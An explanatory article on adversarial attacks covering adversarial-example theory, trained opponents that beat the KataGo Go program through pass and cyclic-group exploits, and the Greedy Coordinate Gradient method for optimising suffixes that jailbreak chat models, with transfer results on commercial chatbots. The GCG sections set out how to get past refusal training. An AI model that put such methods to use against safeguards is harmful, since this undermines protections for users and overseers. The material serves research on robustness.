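# Adversarial Attacks on Language Models and Superhuman Go Programs

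## What an adversarial input is, and how Go programs and chat models work

An adversarial input is one that someone finds by searching for a way to make an AI system fail, even though the system does well on ordinary inputs. Two cases published in 2023 are harder to explain than most. One involves KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent plays Go so badly that novices beat it.

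The other case concerns chat models, which answer in writing and which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) appended a short, mostly unreadable string to such requests, and models complied when they would normally have refused. The string contains no argument or plea that a person could recognise. The same string worked on many requests, and on commercial models that the researchers had not used to find it.

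### Average case, worst case and threat models

The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces work on such inputs to 1988, and to studies in 2004 of how to get messages past spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a way to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks. They followed the gradient, which gives the direction of the small change to the input that most changes the output. In image recognition, the change needed is often too small for a person to see, so the classifier may label a picture an aeroplane when it still looks like a dog.

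A system's performance can be measured on average or in the worst case. Let L(x, y) be the error a system makes on input x when the right answer is y. Average-case performance is the expected error over ordinary inputs, E[L(x, y)]. Worst-case performance is the expected error when an attacker can first change each input by any δ from a permitted set Δ, E[max L(x + δ, y)], where the maximum is over all δ in Δ. A system can do very well on average and very badly in the worst case, because inputs that almost never occur by chance hardly affect the average. The worst case is also much harder to measure, because a successful attack proves only that the weakness is at least that bad, and a failed attack may only mean that nobody searched well enough.

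A threat model states what the attacker can know and do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its internal weights. NIST notes that few real attackers know this much, and that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their victim, the system under attack, was fixed and did not learn during the games. Zou and colleagues used white-box access to several small open models to find attack strings, then tried those strings on commercial chatbots as black boxes. Success on a system not used in the search is called transfer.

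The attacks also differ in what the attacker may change, which matters for any comparison with people. An attacker on an image classifier must keep the change small, which ensures that the right answer stays the same. The Go opponent may make any legal move, and the string added to a chat model's prompt may contain any characters. Failures can still be identified in these cases because the rules of Go determine who won, and the dangerous request remains unchanged before the string.

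### The image-recognition result that raised the question

Researchers long tended to treat adversarial images as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by quirks of a finite training set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn patterns in image collections that do predict the right label but mean nothing to people. On their account, a classifier trained only for accuracy uses these patterns alongside features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

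They made the idea precise for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that over the data its mean is zero and its variance is one. (How furry an image looks could be such a function.) For some ρ > 0, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the right label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

For some γ > 0, it is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging change that the attacker may make:

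E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, and a permitted change to the input can shift the feature's value by 0.5 in either direction. Under attack, the correlation falls to −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong answer. Ordinary training is sensitive only to the correlation without an attack, not to whether a pattern would survive an attack or make sense to a person.

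The main experiment tested whether such patterns carry information about the label. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a wrong target class for most images. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target, then relabelled it as the target. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They trained a fresh classifier on it and tested that classifier on normal photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the targets at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule that always turned each class into the same other class. A classifier trained on the original data got 95.3%, and guessing would get 10%.

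The 43.7% is stronger evidence than the higher figure because those images were labelled by a fixed rule. Their visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class, so a classifier that relied on it should have done worse than chance on normal photographs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, confirmed that the randomly relabelled images provide weaker evidence. A simple linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% after training on them, so some of the original result came from faint traces of ordinary visible features. The same method reached only 6.81% with the fixed-rule images.

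Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more basic objection. He searched for alterations that would fool one particular network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as the standard method did, but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the standard method. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, against 23.7% for standard alterations under the same settings. It had learned the false labels, as one would expect if the alterations contained nothing useful to learn. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they had never claimed that every adversarial image comes from a useful feature. That seems right.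 In these experiments, the alterations that transferred between networks were the ones that carried real information about the data.

Researchers still do not agree on an explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, and likens them to shortcuts specific to one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose an explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlaps are harmless while few features are active, but an attacker can push many unrelated features a little at once. For example, if a thousand features each overlap the target feature by 0.01, pushing each of them by 0.1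 shifts the target by a full unit. In small artificial networks, more superposition meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of superposition.

The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. Elimadi had defined these as non-robust and made them thirty times fainter than the strong ones, so the result shows that the link is possible, but not that it holds in large networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also treats superposition as enough to cause vulnerability, but not as the only cause.

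### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group along those lines are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board.

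A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone played in either one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. *Rules of Weiqi* (weiqi is the Chinese name for Go) states that a group with one eye or none is dead, though in practice it can still escape by connecting to a safe group or capturing the stones around it. Connected stones are safe or captured together, so a player may have to trace a chain across half the board to judge whether one stone is safe.

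The ko rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, which stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. A player may pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points it surrounds. White receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second.

People usually stop playing early, agree which stones are doomed, and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that works without agreement. The Tromp–Taylor rules, set out in *The game of Go*, allow such an agreement only as a practical shortcut and otherwise score the board as it stands. KataGo trained on variants of these rules, most often one that first removes enemy stones from provably safe areas. Stones that a person would consider dead can therefore still count if nobody has captured them.

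### How KataGo learns and chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, roughly how likely it is to be good, and the value estimates who will win. KataGo uses one network for both outputs, though people often speak of a policy network and a value network.

The search then looks ahead, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. As Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes it, each step down the tree follows the move c with the highest score:

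V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move, P(c) is the move's policy probability, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all the alternatives. The left-hand term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the right-hand term favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has rarely tried. After enough steps, the program generally plays the move it has tried most.

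The number of positions the search examines before a move is its number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that their main victim, the strongest KataGo network at the time of their main experiments, played about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe without search, and was much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits. But the policy also determines which moves the search examines. After 400 tries, an untried move with a policy probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.22, while one at 0.01% gets 0.0022 and will probably be passed over unless its rivals look clearly worse. If the 0.01% move is still untried after ten million tries, its bonus is about 0.35. More visits can thus correct a mistaken policy, though this sometimes takes an enormous number of them, and they help less when the value estimates at the ends of the branches are also wrong.

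All this skill comes from self-play. KataGo began with random moves and no human games, played against itself, and trained its network on the results. The core of the training loss is

L = −1.5 · Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + 0.00003 · ‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and ẑ the predicted one, π is the distribution of tries over moves that the search produced, π̂ is the policy's own distribution, and the last term discourages large weights θ. The policy thus learns to predict in one step what the search worked out in hundreds, which makes the next round of searches better. Random noise in the policy during training helps the program stumble on moves it would otherwise ignore. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. KataGo's public training run, which volunteers have kept going since November 2020, has added more than 106 million, and in August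 2026 it began to switch to transformers, the network design behind most language models.

In self-play, a program plays every game against an opponent that is trying to beat it. An idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play does not guarantee such a strategy, because it covers only a small part of the game, mostly positions that a player like KataGo would steer into.

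### How a chat model answers, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Early tokens can strongly affect what follows, because a reply that opens by agreeing to help is likely to continue differently from one that opens with an apology.

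A chat template places the user's message between the developer's standing instructions and a marker showing where the assistant's reply should begin. The user controls only the message, but the model processes the whole text as a single sequence, and any token in the message can influence every token of the reply.

A model that has only learned to continue internet text will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this with further training, called fine-tuning, in which they collect harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the weights to make those refusals more probable. Many also have the model write several answers, get people or another model to rate them, and reinforce the answers that rate well. The resulting chatbots refuse direct requests, but they largely keep their earlier knowledge. Zou and colleagues describe the approach as an after-the-fact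 repair of models that can already produce the harmful text. Refusal is a learned shift in probabilities, most dependable on requests that resemble the training examples. An input that gets past it is called a jailbreak. The unreadable strings, called adversarial suffixes, are jailbreaks that an algorithm has found by optimisation.

### Gaps in competence, or different concepts

Perhaps both failures occur only because the programs have had too little training on unusual inputs. KataGo's training has rarely included the positions that its strange opponent sets up, and a chat model's has rarely included requests that end in gibberish. Human experts also have blind spots, which tend to shrink with a little targeted training.

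The classifiers in the relabelled-photograph experiments were extensively trained and highly accurate, but part of their accuracy came from patterns that people do not use. If something similar holds for Go and language, KataGo's concept of a safe group, or a chat model's concept of a harmful request, may match the human one in almost every ordinary case and still not be the same concept. Training on particular failures might then only change the cases in which the two differ. The existence of an attack does not establish that a system's concepts differ from ours, since Nakkiran's result shows that a determined search can also find errors that carry no information. We therefore have to determine separately for each system whether its failures are local gaps in competence or signs of such a difference.

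## Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

The attack on KataGo grew out of earlier work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play at two-player contests, such as sumo wrestling or getting past a blocker to a finish line. They froze one robot's network and trained an opponent against it, using less than 3% as many time steps as the victim's training had taken. In the blocking game, the new opponent never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the victim's usual opponent. It won because the sight of its contorted posture disrupted the victim's play. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim won 99% of its games against the same adversary, although it did worse against the usual blocker. Opponents that lay limp or moved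 at random won less than 1% of the time in this game, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victim. Training the victim further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but a second round of the attack produced a new adversary that won by tripping the victim.

Those robots were not superhuman, and in a physical simulation a small change in a victim's movements can make it lose. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) tried a similar approach on a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and other board games. According to Wang and colleagues, who were working on the problem at the same time, this attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. The replica's strength is uncertain because it is proprietary and has never played KataGo or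 a person. Wang and colleagues estimated it by three indirect comparisons with other players, and the results ranged from about the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human. KataGo offered a clearer test, since anyone can run it and with enough search it is far stronger than any professional.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method by having the adversary play against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights instead of against itself. They call this victim-play. The adversary learns only from the turns on which it moved, since learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

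Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Let π_V(b | s) be the probability that the victim plays b in position s. To the adversary, the victim is now just part of the environment: the adversary moves, a reply arrives with a fixed probability, and a new position follows. The task is to find the policy π_A that maximises

Pr(adversary wins | π_A, π_V)

This objective does not reward playing Go well in general, so a move that any club player could punish does no harm if this particular victim fails to punish it.

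The search also had to change. KataGo normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is another copy of KataGo. The adversary's search uses its own network only on its own turns, where it chooses moves by much the same formula as KataGo. On the victim's turns, it samples a reply from the victim network's policy. The resulting tree contains the lines this victim is likely to play, which may be very different from the best lines.

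This shortcut treats the victim as a player that does not search. An exact version would run the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, that could take about 2.5 million network evaluations per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with the shortcut, and it still learned to beat victims that did search.

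The adversary's network started with random weights. The threat model did not allow copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also made it more likely that training would find a weakness instead of producing a slightly better KataGo. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and needed about one forty-eighth of the computation per position.

A player that starts from random moves will lose every game to KataGo, so at first it has little to learn from. KataGo's training method already helped with this, because it also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, which makes even a lost game informative. The researchers added a curriculum, a sequence of victims that become steadily harder to beat. They used old versions of the network, which KataGo's developers publish, and moved the adversary on to a later one whenever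 its win rate passed a threshold. The longest curriculum had 28 stages. The adversary first played eleven networks without search, from a very early one to the strongest, and then played the strongest network with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072.

### The pass attack and the patch that stopped it

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network, which played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used about 0.13% as much computation.

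This adversary secures one corner and scatters stones that a person would regard as dead in the areas that KataGo dominates. KataGo passes, the adversary passes, and the game ends. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the scattered stones stay on the board, so KataGo gets no points for empty space that borders both its stones and the adversary's, while the adversary scores its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points, though it was one move away from losing by about 86.

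Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that tell KataGo to follow human custom, which some people suspected had caused it to pass. KataGo had also trained on this scoring rule more than on any other. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the position was not too hard for a neural network to judge. But a small amount of search, 32 visits per move, was enough to stop KataGo from losing to this adversary.

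The researchers then patched the victim by forbidding it to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that it could never lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which confirms that it had been winning because of the victim's early passes. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search.

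However, the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, which the patched program is not allowed to do. Another adversary, trained starting from an early KataGo network, learned to set up sekis and beat the patched program, but it lost to the original. Any attack developed against the patched program therefore also has to be checked against the original.

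### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues reran the same method against the patched victim and found a different strategy. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of the computation used to train KataGo, but only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million. Each game took a lot of computation because the victim searched so heavily in the later stages. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

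An expert player on the team reviewed games from different points in training and saw no consistent strategy in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was leading its victims to build large groups with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that the victim could have captured at once. The victim often then filled one of its own last two liberties and lost the whole group. This strategy beat networks without search but almost never worked against victims searching with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked groups that formed a ring, and near 500 million it began to beat victims that searched.

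In a typical game that the expert analysed in detail, the adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human player would have found that estimate reasonable.

At move 20 White began to build a small square group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played near the edges and let Black dominate the centre. The expert suspected that this helps White later, because a player who is strong in an area can safely ignore moves there.

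At move 74 White began to use its dead stones as the core of a trap. Over the next hundred moves or more, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left while they grew into a chain that formed a ring, with White stones both inside and outside it. For most of this time Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move that, in the expert's view, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found. After move 189 Black could no longer save it. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black could not make up for the loss.

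Such rings are very rare in ordinary play. They also need room, and the adversary built them and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. The attack tends to end in a large win or a large loss, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring. The researchers' page *Cyclic attack* includes ten games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5.

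### How far search helps the victim

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, always with 600 visits per move, against KataGo with different amounts of search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| No search | Original | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
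| 1,000,000 | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 72% | 50 |

The attack also worked on the original program, so it does not depend on the patch. The last two rows cover only 50 games each. A 95% confidence interval for the 72% win rate runs from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

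The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against the million-visit KataGo victim, but in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers replayed the five positions with a search that simulated the victim's search more faithfully, the adversary found the right move in every one. The table may therefore understate how vulnerable KataGo is.

To test the effect of extra search, the team's expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. But the final adversary, which had trained against victims with much more search, set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with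 6.4 moves in the earlier games. The expert also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, and even with a billion visits on each, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. An error in the network's evaluations can persist until the search reaches the capture itself.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then the game has usually been lost for several moves. In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme. A later section explains what causes the misjudgement inside KataGo's network.

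### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Game theorists measure worst-case performance in a two-player game by exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a policy than it would do against perfect play. For a policy π,

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v*

where u(π′, π) is the average result of an opponent π′ against π, and v* is the result when both sides play perfectly. In Go with a fractional komi there are no draws, and with perfect play the same colour would always win. A perfect player that alternates colours therefore wins at least half its games against anyone. Measured in win rates, v* is 50%, and an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games shows that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

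The figure is a lower bound, because training produces one opponent and the definition takes the maximum over all possible opponents. Timbers and colleagues checked how close such bounds can come to the exact value in a form of poker where that value is known. Their trained exploiter won 97% of what a perfect exploiter would win from a player that always calls, and 90% of what it would win from one that acts at random. Nobody can make this check in Go, which has around 10^170 possible positions.

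High exploitability can result from an opponent's better play as well as from a trick. A future KataGo trained for ten times as long would presumably beat today's version most of the time, which would also give a high lower bound on exploitability. Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack, so they tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for non-transitivity, a circle of wins like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and even a novice beats the adversary. If the adversary won through general skill, it would beat the novice too, so its wins must come from errors that KataGo makes and the novice does not. The robots showed a similar pattern, as the victim that could not see its opponent beat the adversary but did worse than the normal victim against ordinary opponents.

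The result also bears on self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. This training leads steadily towards unbeatable play if players can be ranked so that the stronger reliably beat the weaker. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go come closer to such a ranking as players get better. That may hold among players who are all trying to play well, and Wang and colleagues relied on it when they estimated KataGo's strength from ratings. But the ranking fails once someone trains an opponent only to beat one program.

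### Transfer to other Go programs

The researchers also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other programs that learned by self-play, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs ran at settings the researchers expected to be superhuman. With the same amount of search, a weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

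These rates are low, but a player of novice strength should win practically no games against these programs, and even the best professionals almost never do. The adversary was also handicapped because its search predicted replies with KataGo's network, so it kept planning for moves that its opponents did not play. Thirteen wins in 274 games therefore suggest that the programs share a weakness. The count alone does not prove this, but people who learned the ring strategy have since used it to beat both programs.

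A low rate of transfer can also result from a program's playing habits rather than better judgement. Partway through training, the adversary began to lose more often to a very early, weak KataGo network. The team's expert suspected that this network was no better at recognizing the danger than later ones. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

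### Self-play agents in other games

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The best recent comparison comes from *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game designed for AI competitions. Its champion, ByteRL, learned by self-play and plays without search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated an earlier attack in which an opponent trains against a frozen copy of ByteRL. The opponent's win rate peaked at 97.0% and settled at 90.1%, close to the 90.4% in the original study.

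Rubin then attacked two versions of a new agent that does search. It samples possible hands and decks for its opponent and compares plans for the whole turn. The attackers' win rates settled at 61.9% and 69.3%. In direct play against ByteRL, versions of the searching agent scored 50.5% and 56.6%, so agents of similar strength differed by as much as 28 points in how often a trained opponent beat them. The match in strength is approximate because Rubin measured strength and exploitability under somewhat different settings. As in Go, search made the attack less effective but did not stop it. Without a test like the novice's games against the Go adversary, these figures do not show whether the attackers would lose to ordinary players, so part of their success could come from better play.

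*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies a more powerful attacker, one that can remove some of the victim's legal moves. In the largest of several small poker games, a self-play agent lost 0.09 units per hand without interference, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which ones to remove. In a chase on a small grid, random removal cut the agent's average reward from 0.70 to 0.04, and targeted removal cut it to −0.58. These results are weak evidence about blind spots like KataGo's, since even a perfect player would do worse without its best moves.

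Self-play has also produced superhuman agents in other games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that was trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, and ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks in a row. Those opponents were playing to win in the usual way, so the results measure average-case strength. KataGo had a similar reputation before the attacks. It had been public since 2019, and many professionals had played against it and analysed games with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness until they trained an opponent to look for one. Exploitable self-play agents also exist outside Go, but in these studies the only clearly superhuman agents attacked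 in this way were Go programs.

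## Suffixes optimised to make chat models comply

Zou and colleagues attacked chat models by searching for 20 tokens that, placed after a dangerous request, would make a model begin its reply by agreeing to help. They did not have to train a model, whereas the researchers who attacked KataGo had to train a second Go player over about a million games.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

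An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, following the gradient for all of them at once. In text, tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change "river" slightly and has to replace it with a different token. The gradient predicts the effect of such a large change poorly.

This obstacle exists only at the model's input, because a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and everything after that is continuous. Zou and colleagues found it easy to build attacks by adjusting the embeddings directly, but the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, and public chatbots accept only text. Earlier in 2023, other researchers had reported that automatic search could not reliably produce attacks on chat models.

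The techniques needed for a better search already existed. HotFlip (2017) used the gradient to estimate which single replacement would most increase the model's error, and made that replacement without testing it first. Universal triggers (2019) were short phrases that pushed a model towards a chosen output regardless of the text they were added to. For example, adding one word could make a classifier label a negative passage as positive. AutoPrompt (2020) used the gradient only to list promising replacements, then ran the model on them to find the best one.

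### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The algorithm of Zou and colleagues, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, extends AutoPrompt. Let x be the whole input, including the request and the suffix, and let y₁, …, y_H be the tokens with which the attacker wants the reply to begin. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The attacker changes only the suffix and looks for the one with the lowest loss. The target is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that has agreed to a specific request usually goes on to answer it. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because many answers would work for the attacker and each would fit only one request. A single agreeable word would be too little, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

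To get a gradient, GCG represents the token at position i as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. The model's calculations still work if these entries take values between 0 and 1, so the loss has a gradient gᵢ with respect to them. The estimated effect of replacing the current token xᵢ with another token w is

change in L ≈ gᵢ[w] − gᵢ[xᵢ]

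The second term is the same for every w, so the most promising replacements are those with the most negative gᵢ[w]. One backward pass gives these estimates for every token at every position.

GCG then shortlists the 256 most promising tokens at each position and draws 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists. It runs the model on each altered suffix to compute the exact loss and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, even if it is worse than the current one. It then repeats the process with a new gradient. AutoPrompt also computes the exact loss of its candidates, but at each step it picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there.

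A harmless example with invented numbers shows one step. Suppose a model that is asked to name a colour nearly always answers "Red", and the attacker wants "Blue". The suffix has two positions and a vocabulary of five words: *lamp*, *river*, *sky*, *seven* and *and*. It currently reads *lamp lamp*, which gives "Blue" a probability of 0.02 and a loss of −ln 0.02 = 3.91. The gradient yields these estimated changes in the loss:

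| Replacement | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| *sky* | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| *river* | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| *and* | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| *seven* | +0.3 | −0.2 |

With a shortlist of two words per position, *sky* and *river* qualify at both. That leaves four possible swaps, and the attacker runs the model on all of them:

| New suffix | Estimated loss | Actual probability of "Blue" | Actual loss |
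|---|---|---|---|
| *sky lamp* | 2.31 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| *river lamp* | 3.01 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| *lamp river* | 2.11 | 0.015 | 4.20 |
| *lamp sky* | 2.81 | 0.12 | 2.12 |

GCG keeps *lamp sky*. HotFlip would have used the estimates alone and chosen *lamp river*, which makes "Blue" less likely than before. AutoPrompt would have done no better than *sky lamp* if it had picked the first position for this step.

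In the real search, the suffix has 20 tokens. Llama 2, one of the models attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes. GCG evaluates 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, which is fewer than the roughly 640,000 single-token swaps available at any one step.

A search that covers so little of the space can succeed only if the gradient guides it very well or if working suffixes are fairly common. Some later evidence favours the second explanation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG on a related task, making AI agents obey instructions hidden in the emails and documents they read. Drawing replacement tokens at random instead of from the gradient's shortlist raised the attack's success rate on a small Qwen model from about 25% to about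 33%. For that task, at least, testing many candidates and keeping the best seems to matter more than the gradient.

### One suffix for many requests

The more requests a suffix works on, the more universal it is. To find universal suffixes, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients for several requests, after limiting the size of each gradient so that no single request could dominate. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start.

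They optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, a lightly safeguarded open model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse. AutoPrompt matched the 98% on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2, so considering every position at each step made a large difference on Llama 2. Two methods that adjust embeddings and convert them back into tokens succeeded on at most 6% of the new requests with either model.

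A harder test was to make the model produce an exact harmful sentence, and each attack searched for a separate suffix for each sentence. GCG succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

Surprisingly, suffixes that GCG optimised for one request each worked only 56% of the time on Llama 2, while a single suffix optimised for 25 requests together worked on 88% of them. This may be because a suffix fitted to one request can make the model begin with the target opening without giving a real answer after it, which is less likely when the suffix is fitted to 25 requests at once.

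### Transfer to commercial chatbots in 2023

To attack commercial chatbots, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes jointly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. They optimised a third on these and two versions of another open model, Guanaco, and made a fourth by joining the first three. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour) on 388 new requests.

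| Model | Request alone | Best of the three short suffixes | Any of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, which count a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. This is reasonable for an attacker who can try again, but it overstates how well any one suffix transfers. Because PaLM-2's answers vary, the researchers sampled eight for each suffix, which gave each suffix eight chances to succeed. Longer suffixes did not always help. The joined suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often asked the user to clarify.

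In the run with four open models, the suffix's success on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models kept decreasing. The later steps apparently fitted the suffix to peculiarities of those open models.

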